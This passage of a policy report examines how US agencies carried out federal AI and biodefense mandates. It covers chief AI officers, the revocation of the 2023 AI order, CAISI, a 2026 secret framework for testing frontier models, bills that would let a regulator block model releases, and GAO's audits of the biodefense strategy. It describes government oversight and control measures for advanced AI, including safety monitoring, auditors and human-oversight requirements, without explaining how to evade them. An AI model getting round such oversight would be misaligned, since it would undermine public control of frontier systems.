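The order also required OMB to tell agencies how to govern their own use of AI. In a March 2024 memo, OMB told each agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days and publish a compliance plan within 180. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, looked for these officers and plans at 266 agencies up to October 20, 2024, and interviewed some of the officers. Their study also covers money and staff, which the tracker does not.

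Eighty agencies had publicly named a chief AI officer. That is 30 percent of all agencies, but it includes 33 of the 35 largest. Others may have given a name to OMB without publishing it. Of the 80 officers, 71 (89 percent) held the post in addition to another job, such as chief information officer. Only the Justice Department appointed someone from outside government, a professor of computer science. Giving an existing official a second title provides a contact for questions about AI, but it does not add anyone to do the work. Some officers defended the arrangement, saying that a full-time post could be wasteful at a small agency and that an insider already knows the agency's systems. Officers at larger agencies saw more value in a dedicated post, because questions from Congress and the press could leave little time for anything else.

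The plans were far more complete than their predecessors. Fifty-five agencies published either a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use the kinds of AI the memo covered. All 24 of the largest departments and agencies published plans, 19 of them on time and the rest within weeks. OMB had supplied a template, and enough agencies copied its wording that the researchers could reconstruct it from the plans. They then scored 42 plans on how fully each addressed the template's instructions. Thirty-seven of the 42 described a body to oversee AI, but only 14 explained how that body would achieve its goals. Twenty-five agencies had developed guidance on generative AI, 14 reported safeguards for its use, and nine explained how the safeguards worked. The numbers fall at each step from announcing a policy to explaining how it operates, roughly as Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling would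 predict.

Money was scarcer still. Only 94 of the 266 agencies mentioned AI activities in their fiscal 2025 budget requests, and 60 of those gave AI a separate amount. The Defense Department asked for $435 million for its digital and AI office. Other agencies that asked for money to support their chief AI officers requested an average of $270,000. Only 20 agencies asked for staff to support the officer, and those outside the Defense Department asked for one to nine people each. Agencies may also have paid for AI work from general technology budgets, which the study could not measure. Requests do not guarantee funding, and in its plan the Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded".

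Wang and colleagues warn that short reporting deadlines and a focus on risk rules could encourage "compliance theater", in which agencies follow the formal rules but nobody leads. They base this on interviews and acknowledge that the officers they spoke to may not be typical and that they could not measure how well the new arrangements worked. The budget figures partly support the warning. By late 2024, most large agencies had an officer, a committee and a plan, but few had asked Congress for more than a handful of people to make use of them.

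### Why the 2023 order scored better

Some of the improvement comes from how it was measured. The 2022 study had no score for work in progress, and it covered many vague duties that nobody could verify. Wang and colleagues make the most direct comparison between the two sets of agency plans, but it is not quite fair either. They compare the 12 percent of agencies that published AI plans under the 2019 order with the 86 percent of large agencies that responded to the 2024 memo, and the earlier group of 41 included small regulators such as the Federal Maritime Commission. Nineteen of the 41 are among the government's 24 largest agencies, and five of those 19, or 26 percent, had published a plan a year and a half after the deadline. All 24 published one in 2024, within weeks of the deadline. The gap is smaller than it first appears, but most of it is real.

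Named owners and short deadlines, which Stanford HAI praises in the 2023 order, cannot fully explain its better record, because the AI in Government Act had them too. That statute told OMB and OPM what to produce and when, and both agencies missed every deadline. It called for OMB guidance on the use of AI by October 2021. OMB issued guidance on that subject on March 28, 2024, more than two years after the Act's deadline but within the month set by the executive order.

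The biggest change was the increased attention from the White House and OMB. The White House created an AI council to coordinate the work and published lists of completed tasks with their deadlines. OMB provided a template for the plans and a standard web address for the inventories. Compliance was also best where OMB has the most leverage. The 24 largest agencies are subject to a 1990 law that strengthened OMB's authority over their finances, and all of them published compliance plans. Of the 11 other large independent agencies, only six published a plan or a statement that they used no AI. Nearly all the agencies that responded to the 2022 study were also among the 24 largest.

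Public reporting probably helped too. Stanford HAI says that after the earlier study and the press coverage, Congress held hearings and asked agencies for regular updates, and that the administration seemed to have learned from the criticism. Stanford HAI is not a neutral judge of its own trackers' influence, but the hearings would have given agencies a reason to respond regardless of who prompted them.

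Two other explanations would make the order itself less important. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had made AI a prominent political issue, so agencies might have done more even without a new order. Stanford HAI suggests that the deadlines were short partly because much of the work was already under way, as it was for the research computing program. The administration also had a reason to hurry. The president's first term was due to end in January 2025, and if he lost the election, his successor could cancel the work, so agencies had little more than a year to finish it.

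## What remained after the 2023 AI order was revoked

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Revoking an order ends its instructions to agencies but does not undo what they have already done, such as publishing guides or proposing rules. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

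Work that survived the revocation probably had some other support, such as a statute, a budget line or people who used it. A lapse is harder to interpret, since the new administration could end effective work simply because it opposed the policy.

### What outlasted the order

The AI Safety Institute stayed inside NIST, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and turned it toward national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The center had no authorizing statute. Congress still provided up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

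In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year for it through fiscal 2032. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a later act. Representative Jay Obernolte of California, the bill's Republican sponsor, called the amount "insufficient" for the center's duties and proposed $100 million a year. He withdrew that amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed, and also withdrew one that would have lifted a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. The institute outlasted the order, but with a tenth of the budget Obernolte proposed.

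The pilot of the National AI Research Resource also had no statute of its own by then. The same committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would give it one. Obernolte argued that without a shared resource, advanced research might happen only inside large companies. The program directly benefits university researchers, and few reports have a constituency like that.

The agency AI inventories had the strongest legal basis. Congress had required them in a defense authorization act in December 2022, so revoking the order did not end the requirement. But the requirement lasts only five years. Unless Congress renews it, the inventories will depend on OMB's instructions again from around the start of 2028.

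The chief AI officer posts survived the order's revocation, though no statute requires them. OMB created the posts in a 2024 memo that has since been rescinded, as Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* records. On April 3, 2025, OMB issued a replacement, M-25-21, which told each agency to keep or name such an officer within 60 days. The AI in Government Act requires OMB to keep updating its guidance on agencies' use of AI, so OMB had to have some memo in place, and the new administration used the officers to pursue its own goal of faster adoption. A later OMB could drop the posts by rewriting the memo.

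The hiring powers fared worse. OPM had allowed agencies to hire AI specialists without the usual ranking of candidates, relying on civil service law as well as the order. But Trump froze civilian hiring on the day he revoked the order, so agencies could make little use of this faster process. The government still needed technical staff, and in December 2025 the administration started its own program, the U.S. Tech Force, to recruit technologists. In June 2026 Trump told OPM to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

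The reporting duties on AI developers ended with the order because the Defense Production Act, the law behind them, allowed the Commerce Department to require reports but did not oblige it to. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office. The proposed rule on cloud companies' foreign customers was also unfinished.

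Most of the guidance documents remained available. NIST's companion guide on generative AI belongs to a voluntary framework that Congress ordered in a 2020 law, and the administration chose to have NIST revise the framework rather than withdraw it. Keeping a guide online takes almost no effort, though, so its continued availability is weak evidence that anybody uses it.

A policy on gene synthesis was neither fully kept nor fully dropped. In 2024 the Biden administration set rules for companies that sell genetic material to screen their customers, to make it harder to order the parts of a dangerous pathogen. Trump called for a revised version by August 2025. A year after that date it had not appeared, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which summarizes reporting by the Washington Post. The White House said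 it had been developing policy for over a year, though staff cuts had at times left nobody there working only on biosecurity.

The three measures aimed at private companies (developers' reports, the cloud rule and gene-synthesis screening) all lapsed or stalled. Measures that gave something to agencies or researchers mostly continued in some form. Companies had objected to the reporting duty from the start, and an administration that wanted lighter regulation had no reason to keep it. These results therefore reflect politics as much as how well established each measure was.

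### The mandates that replaced it

The new administration also gave agencies tasks with deadlines. Stanford HAI's newest study of such orders dates from January 2025, so there is no line-by-line assessment of how agencies carried out the later tasks. The table covers six prominent tasks whose deadlines and outcomes are both on record.

| Task | Ordered | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace OMB's 2024 memos on AI | January 2025 | March 24, 2025 | Issued April 3, 2025 |
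| Write an AI Action Plan | January 2025 | July 22, 2025 | Published July 23, 2025 |
| Revise the gene-synthesis screening policy | May 2025 | August 2025 | Not issued by August 2026 |
| Issue OMB guidance on buying politically neutral AI | July 2025 | November 20, 2025 | Issued December 11, 2025 |
| Create a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | December 2025 | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9, 2026 |
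| Design a voluntary framework for testing frontier models | June 2026 | August 1, 2026 | Reported finished on time, not published |

Agencies met two of the six deadlines, missed three by three weeks or less, and still hadn't finished the sixth task a year after it was due. Overall, they were much quicker than in Trump's first term, when OMB's guidance on regulating AI came out more than a year late. This fits the explanation that agencies deliver when the White House is paying attention. But these are also the tasks the White House cared about most, so a full list might look worse.

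Two larger groups of tasks are missing from the table. The AI Action Plan recommended more than 90 federal actions but set dates for almost none of them, so for most of them nobody can show that an agency is late. OMB's April 2025 memo required the largest agencies to publish AI strategies by September 30, 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services released its strategy that December, about two months late, after a government shutdown that began the day after the deadline. This one case doesn't show how often agencies missed the deadline, and counting the other agencies' strategies would show only whether they exist.

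The Justice Department's task force led to action in court, not only a document. Within months of the December order, which set a 30-day deadline, the department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The department already had lawyers and the authority to sue, so it needed no new money or statute.

### A framework delivered on time and in secret

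In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes it as this administration's first order to give the government a part in assessing the security capabilities of advanced AI before release. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026), Charlie Bullock writes that officials had spent months dismissing such risks, and he traces their change of attitude to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its hacking abilities. If he is right, a new model did more to bring back government testing than any earlier mandate.

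The order sets eight dated tasks, five due in 30 days and three in 60. Several would be hard to fail. Two direct officials to "prioritize" cyber defense by taking appropriate action, and another directs OMB to determine whether any grant programs have money for AI tools that find software flaws. OMB could comply by finding that none do. Other tasks are more concrete, such as forming a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software vulnerabilities. The order provides no money for the tasks and makes everything subject to available appropriations.

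The most important tasks concern the most capable models, known as frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The 2023 reporting duties were compulsory and broader. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI by name, so CAISI could keep its budget and still lose the work its predecessor was set up to do.

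The framework met its August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Under the rule Stanford HAI applied to the 2023 order, an official's word would not have been enough to count the framework as implemented.

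Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, then sued under freedom-of-information law, and the government handed over 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, described them as revealing the policy only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The lawsuit is an example of fire-alarm oversight, but it uncovered little about the policy.

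Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, although the framework is labeled voluntary. Conner notes that the public does not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. If the licensing description is accurate, the framework changed companies' behavior more than most published strategies do. A secret document can be effective, then, but outsiders cannot check its quality or whether officials apply it evenly.

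In September the president signed another order, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and announced an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The vice president praised it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord contained four commitments but no dates. In December a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on dates with the companies. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

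By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish. The White House has in effect given companies the kind of task list that presidents usually give agencies. It will be easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but much harder to learn whether the auditor found anything or the company acted on it.

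### What Congress ordered

Congress placed its own AI mandates mainly in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which it passed in December 2025. The act includes provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Section 1535, which addresses the most distant risk, orders the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast how advanced AI will develop, including systems that approach artificial general intelligence (roughly, human-level ability across most tasks), and write a policy for adopting and controlling them. It must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and ends in December 2027.

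This mandate is better designed than many. The act names senior officials who can give orders to the whole department, and it calls for a policy as well as a study. But the committee is short-lived, and the act sets no date after the report for anyone to explain what happened to its advice. The department must also plan for systems more advanced than any that existed when Congress wrote the act, which gave the committee ten months from its creation to report.

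Another section of the act requires a cross-functional team to assess the AI models the department uses. The deadline for forming the team was June 1, 2026, and its assessment framework is due a year later. This requirement comes closer to building capacity, because it calls for staff with ongoing duties.

Neither mandate is easy to follow from outside. An internal committee can start work without an announcement, and if the department published nothing, Stanford's researchers would have to score the committee's creation as "not known." The report may not help either, because reports to the Armed Services committees are exempt from the public repository that Congress created in 2022. As of early December 2026, the steering committee's most important product was not due for nearly two months, so nobody can yet say whether it met that deadline.

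### Bills that would let a regulator stop a release

By then some members of Congress wanted more than reports. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Seven weeks later the two introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, which would have required large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

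*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under consideration in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Main lever |
|---|---|---|---|
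| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent verifiers | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent verifiers | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, power to block, and liability for models' unintended actions |

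The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

These bills depart from an approach that had been gaining support elsewhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. This requirement has the same weaknesses as a mandated report, because the readers know less than the writer and may have no way to act. A regulator that can refuse a release doesn't depend on a committee reading a report.

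A duty to get approval also changes who suffers from delay. A late agency report affects Congress, which may not notice. But if a company cannot release a model without approval, any delay costs it money, so it will press for a decision. Fenced funds put similar pressure on an agency. A statute would also be harder to undo than the 2023 reporting duty, which a president revoked by executive order.

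The strongest objection to a release gate concerns capacity. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's comment on an earlier blueprint for such a gate, argues that it would work only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. An agency with $10 million a year could end up approving models it had barely examined, or holding back safe models for months because it had nobody to test them. The bunching of drug approvals just before the FDA's deadlines suggests that pressure to decide quickly is also risky.

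The sponsors also disagree about who should do the testing. Andrew Freedman's organization, Fathom, promotes independent verification. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argues that the technology moves faster than any law, so a competitive market of accountable verifiers will work better than fixed rules. The Institute for Security and Technology responds that there are only about five frontier labs, and that with so few, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Private verifiers would spare CAISI much of the work, but someone would still have to check them.

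Others, such as Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argue that a federal law must replace state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing (Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*). Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticized it as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

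Delay may be the biggest weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not start until mid-2028, assuming the regulator kept to its schedule. If it had to write safety standards first and ran over by 386 days, the average that Gersen and O'Connell found for late rules, the standards would arrive more than two and a half years after the law.

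## Biodefense strategies from 2004 to 2026, as audited by GAO

Federal mandates on biodefense, the effort to prevent and respond to epidemics, laboratory accidents and biological attacks, have a longer history than those on AI. The AI mandates are too recent for anyone to have followed one from the law that ordered it to the document that replaced it. Congress ordered a national biodefense strategy in 2016, the White House issued it in 2018, GAO audited it in 2020, and a new administration rewrote it in 2022. GAO also recorded what happened to its recommendations, so the evidence covers the years after the strategy's release as well as the release itself.

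### From a directive to a mandated strategy

A presidential directive of April 2004, *Biodefense for the 21st Century*, divided biodefense into four functions: threat awareness, prevention and protection, surveillance and detection, and response and recovery. No single department could cover all four. The Department of Homeland Security ran air samplers meant to detect a biological attack, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) tracked human disease, and the Department of Agriculture monitored livestock and crops. States, hospitals and companies owned much of what the country would need in an outbreak.

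GAO concentrated early on biosurveillance, the continuous gathering and analysis of information about disease in people, animals and plants. In 2010 it called for a national biosurveillance strategy and a designated leader, and by July 2012 the government had a strategy. The experience of the National Biosurveillance Integration Center, part of Homeland Security, suggests that a plan can do little without authority behind it. The center was supposed to combine data from across the government, but in 2009 GAO found that other agencies were not giving it enough data or staff. According to GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020), the center then carried out GAO's recommendations and worked with those agencies on a strategic plan, but many of its problems remained in 2015. The plan could define the center's job, but it gave other agencies no new reason to share their data. GAO suggested that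 Congress might give the center more authority or assign its job to other agencies.

From March 2011 GAO also argued that biodefense as a whole needed one strategy and a permanent leader with enough time, authority and money. The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (now the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense) made the same recommendation in October 2015. In December 2016 Congress used the defense authorization act for fiscal 2017 to order the Departments of Defense, HHS, Homeland Security and Agriculture to write a strategy and an implementation plan together. It listed eight elements for the strategy and told GAO to review the result.

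In October 2017 GAO reported that the government had no way to use information about threats to set budget priorities across all its biodefense agencies. GAO made no recommendation because it saw the coming strategy, which Congress had ordered, as the opportunity to create a way to do this. An order for a strategy can therefore postpone other pressure on agencies until the strategy is finished.

The White House issued the strategy on September 18, 2018, almost 21 months after the law. The same day, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 14, which set up a structure for carrying out the strategy. Senior officials told The Washington Times (2018) that Trump had seen no clear line of accountability for responding to an attack. The memorandum put the health secretary, Alex Azar, in charge of a steering committee of eight agency heads. A Biodefense Coordination Team at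 HHS, with staff from many agencies, was to do the daily work under the committee.

### What GAO looks for in a national strategy

GAO set out the characteristics of a good national strategy in 2004, when it was evaluating the government's counterterrorism plans. For biodefense, it combined those characteristics with its advice on cooperation between agencies, risk management and large reforms. The table lists the main tests GAO applied and its findings in 2020.

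| What GAO looks for | What it found |
|---|---|
| A clear purpose and scope | Met. The strategy covers natural, accidental and deliberate threats |
| Goals, objectives and shared terms | Met. It has five goals, more than 240 activities and common definitions |
| The resources needed, their sources and where to direct them | A process for working this out, not yet tested |
| Which agencies lead, support and act as partners | A committee and a team, but no agency assigned to any of the 240 activities |
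| Measures and milestones for checking results | Drafted but not approved |
| An agreed way to make and enforce joint decisions | Missing |

Officials can meet the first two tests by writing carefully. The others require agencies to accept duties or give something up, and the strategy did worse on those. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict this pattern, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the difficult parts take longer and GAO reviewed the strategy early.

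GAO had already compared the strategy with the law that ordered it. Three analysts and a lawyer separately scored the strategy and the memorandum on the eight required elements, then met to settle their differences. In March 2019 GAO told Congress that the documents largely covered five of the eight. Its top score required only that a document mention every part of an element, even without much detail. One of the five would be hard to fail, because it required only "any other matters" that the four secretaries considered necessary.

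The three incomplete elements were an inventory of existing plans and laws, a catalogue of current programs, and a description of each agency's role. Congress would have learned from them what the government was already doing and who was responsible. HHS officials said they had sent Congress the inventory along with the strategy, but not all officials elsewhere agreed that the work was finished.

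### The 2020 audit

GAO conducted the full audit from October 2018 to February 2020. Its staff interviewed officials twice at each of the eight agencies on the steering committee: HHS, Defense, Homeland Security, Agriculture, State, Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department, represented by the FBI. They also interviewed staff at OMB but could not interview the biodefense experts on the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and security policy.

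The memorandum set out a yearly cycle. Each agency would list all its biodefense programs and their budgets. The coordination team would check the lists for gaps, shortfalls and duplication. Senior officials would then agree on joint guidance for agencies to follow in their budget requests.

Officials at six agencies called the process for finding gaps somewhat well designed, and those at the other two called it very well designed. Officials from three agencies said that the government had never before listed its biodefense activities for every kind of threat. This is evidence that the mandate gave agencies a new working procedure, a shared catalogue. The strategy's content was less new. Officials at most of the agencies said that they had deliberately written it to reflect their current priorities or existing policies, so many of the 240 activities would probably have happened anyway.

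The first round of data was poor. Some agencies had no budget line for biodefense, so staff had to estimate what share of a general emergency program counted as biodefense. One agency assigned the work to program managers who did not know enough about budgets, and had to bring in help from its comptroller's office. At another, nobody worked on the task full time. Software problems and a government shutdown added to the difficulties. GAO found that agencies had concentrated on meeting the memorandum's dates before all the processes were fully developed. Agencies finished the collection in June 2019. Some officials worried that later rounds would use these figures as a baseline and carry the errors forward.

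GAO's more serious finding was that HHS had no documented method for analyzing the data. The memorandum required the coordination team to find gaps and redundancies but did not define either term. Officials at four agencies did not know how the team would use the data they had sent. The team also had no consistent way to count what states, cities, hospitals and companies could contribute, even though local health workers nearly always see the first signs of an outbreak.

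GAO also found no agreed way to decide whether to move resources between agencies, or to enforce such a decision. Officials at only one of the eight agencies thought the new bodies were well placed to assign new duties when they found a gap. Four agencies were reluctant to divert money from their main missions, and officials at four said the steering committee had no authority over how an agency spent its budget. HHS pointed to the National Security Council's usual process for settling disputes, but GAO found that the memorandum governing that process included no steps for reaching agreement on shared resources.

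Suppose, for example, that the catalogue lists $30 million a year for testing cattle for a disease and $2 million for testing people for it. Officials need a method to decide whether this is a gap, since the answer depends on how likely each kind of outbreak is, how much harm it would do and how many tests the states already have. If they find a gap, they also need someone with the authority to move money out of the cattle program. Without both the method and the authority, even an accurate catalogue would not change how the money is spent.

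Delays at the White House made things worse. The memorandum gave officials 120 days, until mid-January 2019, to prepare the measures of success and the list of agency roles for National Security Council staff to approve. All eight agencies said they had drafted both, but a year after the deadline the staff had not approved them. Officials at two agencies attributed a "lapse in momentum" to turnover on the council. OMB staff expected the joint guidance to first influence budgets in the fiscal 2022 cycle, more than two years after the strategy came out.

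Coordination also lacked funding. HHS requested $5 million for fiscal 2020 to administer the strategy Congress had ordered, but Congress did not include the money in the department's appropriation. Officials at five agencies said the coordination team needed staff on loan from member agencies, but not every agency could spare someone full time.

### What became of the four recommendations

GAO published the audit on February 19, 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading. It made four recommendations to the health secretary. HHS agreed with all of them, and GAO later recorded the outcomes.

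| What GAO recommended | HHS's response in 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plan how to help agencies adapt to working together, with feedback and training | Agreed, and described a yearly survey and an outreach plan | Closed as no longer valid |
| Document how to analyze the data, including resources outside the federal government | Agreed, but repeated steps that it had already described | Closed as no longer valid |
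| Plan how to staff and sustain the coordination team | Agreed, and cited its $5 million request | Closed as no longer valid |
| Document how agencies make and enforce joint decisions | Agreed, and said that draft charters were awaiting approval | Carried out in August 2020 |

The fourth recommendation led to a written procedure in which the coordination team's members propose, discuss and vote on priorities, with some votes or criteria weighted more heavily. Charters describe what each body does, from the working groups up to the secretaries on the steering committee. GAO judged that this should make joint decisions clearer and closed the recommendation. The procedure supplied a way to choose priorities, which the audit had found missing. But GAO describes no new power to make an agency pay for a priority it had voted against, and the lack of such a power was the other half of the problem.

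HHS agreed to the second recommendation but argued that the memorandum did not require the team to formally analyze resources outside the federal government. GAO disagreed and pointed to the 2016 law, which called for a strategy covering the whole of government and the capabilities it needed. On staffing, HHS submitted further budget requests, but they covered its own work rather than the needs of the whole team, which had more than a dozen member agencies. When HHS surveyed the members in 2019 and 2020, many said they did not have enough staff to support the team.

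The team ceased to exist in October 2022 under a new strategy. In February 2024, HHS told GAO that it no longer had the authority to carry out the first two recommendations and had decided that the third, a staffing plan for the team, was unnecessary. Both positions are reasonable, but they don't explain why HHS didn't carry out the recommendations in the 32 months between the audit and the team's end, when it had the authority and had agreed to act. The pandemic occupied HHS for much of that time, which may account for some of the delay.

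GAO has closed all four recommendations, although HHS carried out only one. Progress on GAO's wider set of biodefense recommendations has also been slow. GAO's *Biodefense* (2022) reported that 25 of its 29 recent recommendations on biodefense were still open in January 2022. GAO had made 16 of them only in August 2021, so agencies had had little time to act on those. GAO's *Biodefense* (2023) found 21 still open in March 2023, a year and a half after GAO made the 16. The 21 included the three recommendations that GAO later closed as no longer valid.

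### What the 2022 strategy changed

The Biden White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022), issued that October, updated the 2018 strategy and added pandemic preparedness and global health security to the title. The larger change was in a new memorandum, National Security Memorandum 15, which moved the lead role from HHS to the White House. The memorandum also abolished the coordination team without transferring its responsibilities to another body, and set up a data collection process that HHS expected to take less work.

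The move addressed the weakness the audit had found in the steering committee. Veterans Affairs, the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency had all told GAO either that the committee and its team had little authority to direct other agencies or that so many members would find it hard to agree. White House staff speak for the president, who can settle a dispute between two secretaries. Some of the old team's experience was also kept. HHS told GAO that the team's members had been deeply involved in revising the strategy and that their work had shaped the new method of collecting data.

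But the new arrangement depended on the White House keeping staff assigned to biodefense, and White House staff usually change with the president. It also gave the lead to the White House, where GAO had the least access. Its auditors had been unable to interview the National Security Council's experts for the 2020 report. GAO was reviewing the new strategy and its governance when it closed the old recommendations in 2024, but it does not appear to have published the results. Without a public audit of the 2022 strategy to compare with the 2020 one, nobody outside the government can say with confidence whether the change worked.

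### A White House office created by law

In the same year, Congress gave the White House a more permanent structure through the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which required an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy to coordinate the departments. According to the American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office* (2023), the office opened in July 2023 and took over from the White House teams for COVID-19 and mpox. Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general, became its first director. The Act also requires the office to produce a preparedness review every two years and an outlook report every five.

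A standing office with a director and staff was responsible for these reports, whereas agencies have to fit most mandated documents in around their other work. In Think Global Health, a former leader of the office who served with Friedrichs credits it with coordinating responses to mpox, Marburg virus and bird flu. The office also mapped the government's spending on drugs, vaccines and tests for emergencies, to find out what the country had and lacked. GAO had been asking for that kind of analysis across all of biodefense. The former leader has an interest in the office's reputation, and no outside evaluation confirms how much the office achieved.

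Estimates of its size vary. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports 15 employees at the peak in 2024, the article in Think Global Health more than 20, and Goodman's CNN article, *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*, about 20. Three former officials who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post gave a larger figure of up to 30, which covers everyone at the White House who worked on biological security at the end of the Biden administration. The Post's report appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026).

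The second Trump administration inherited only six people in the pandemic office, according to Think Global Health, so most of the staff losses came with the change of president, when White House staff often leave. The new administration chose not to replace those who left, and the remaining six had gone by the end of June 2025. Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert who handled the subject on the National Security Council, resigned in July. NOTUS describes him as the pandemic office's appointed head, but Think Global Health says the appointment never took effect. His departure left no senior White House official responsible for pandemics or biodefense.

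Congress had written the office into law, but that did not keep it staffed. From the middle of 2025, it had nobody to write the reports the law required. The article calls leaving the office unstaffed a failure to meet a legal obligation. A statute can require an office to exist and to send reports, but making a president staff it is much harder. The law still left the office in place for someone to revive, whereas the coordination team at HHS, which existed only under a presidential memorandum, disappeared when a new memorandum replaced the old one.

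For about a year the White House relied on a small, changing group. Former officials told the Post that it included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time researcher from the think tank RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field, and an Air Force doctor. Reorganizations also broke up parts of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that dealt with biological threats.

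The staff losses coincided with missed deadlines. In 2025 Trump ordered a White House office to issue new rules for gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous, with deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days. In July 2026 a former official told NOTUS that the rules were still unfinished because the people working on them kept leaving. The administration released a policy a few weeks later. The revised rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA were also late. A White House official told the Post that the Biden-era screening policy had been inadequate despite all the staff who worked on it. A large team can write a weak policy, but that doesn't explain why the replacement took so long.

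### Reopening the office

The office came back in 2026 as a large Ebola outbreak spread in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Post dated the revival to the spring, while NOTUS reported that the new head, Sara Brenner, was appointed in early July. Brenner, a former FDA official, was on loan from HHS and was the office's only employee. Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, rejoined the National Security Council at about the same time. Former officials praised both women's experience, but one said that nobody could run the office "as an army of one".

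It was also unclear which plans were in force. The Biden office had spent much of its time on a playbook for responding to outbreaks, which went to the National Security Council when the office lost its staff. One former official told NOTUS that the administration had probably consulted the playbook since then, but did not know how closely the administration was following it. The former official expected Brenner and Idowu to use it. In July 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) filed freedom-of-information requests for the playbook and any plans that had replaced it.

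In early December 2026, the health secretary named Brenner acting commissioner of the FDA, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post*. It is unclear whether she will also keep the pandemic post. If she leaves it and nobody replaces her, the office will be empty again about five months after its revival.

### Does reorganization mean less preparedness?

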